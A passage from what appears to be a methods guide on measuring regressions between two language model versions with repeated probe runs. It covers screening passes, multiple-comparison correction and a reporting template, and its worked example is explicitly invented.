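Screening with one pass misses the smaller fall more than half the time, because there is only a 45% chance that the reference succeeds and the candidate fails. But when it flags the right probe, the team can run around 40 fresh passes of it on each model. Three screening passes are a better compromise because they catch most real changes, leave about 25 fresh passes for each flagged probe, and give a rough estimate of the battery's variance.

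This is close to the advice in an engineering post by Indeed, the job-search company, which suggests starting with three or five runs per input and using a pilot to decide whether to add more. Indeed also distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory analysis. In exploratory work, a team can look at how the results change as it adds runs, but to draw a firm conclusion it should fix the number of runs in advance and correct for multiple comparisons. If a team keeps adding runs until a probe reaches p < 0.05, it will eventually find false positives in many probes.

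Single-pass screening alone is reasonable if a missed regression would be easy to fix later, or if the team expects a very large effect. It's a poor basis for explaining why a particular probe changed, or for rejecting a candidate that scored 5/8.

### Reporting a comparison

A useful report gives readers enough information to check whether a difference exceeds the noise. *DecoyCount* is a good model. It measures the noise floor before comparing configurations, reports every difference against it, and describes smaller differences as "flat". For a short battery, "not resolved" is probably better than "flat", because small samples can easily miss a real change.

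*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends keeping the full text of every answer for regrading. The report should also state when the runs took place. Zhang and Long warn that a temporary fault affecting several runs in one condition can distort p-values in either direction, and readers can't judge this risk without the schedule.

The template below uses the worked example. The settings and schedule are invented, like the results.

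| What to report | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Models and settings | Reference and candidate, both at temperature 1 with the same system prompt |
| Probes and grader | Eight probes with fixed wording, graded by a fixed rule |
| Passes and schedule | Ten per model, interleaved, two on each of five days |
| Failed requests | None; the plan was to retry them and not count them as wrong answers |
| Noise floor | Two successes for single passes; about 0.8 for averages of ten |
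| Average score | 6.3 for the reference, 5.5 for the candidate; difference −0.8, 95% interval −1.61 to 0.01 |
| Tests planned in advance | Fisher's test on all eight probes, with Holm correction |
| Changes found | Probe 4 fell from 10/10 to 2/10; p = 0.0007, or 0.006 after correction; 95% interval for the fall 38 to 94 points |
| Differences not resolved | Probe 7 went from 5/10 to 3/10; 95% interval from a fall of 53 points to a rise of 20 |
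| Fresh passes after selection | None yet; the size of the fall on probe 4 may be slightly overestimated |
| Scope of the claim | These eight probes in this wording |
| Stored data | All 160 answers and grades, listed by probe and pass |
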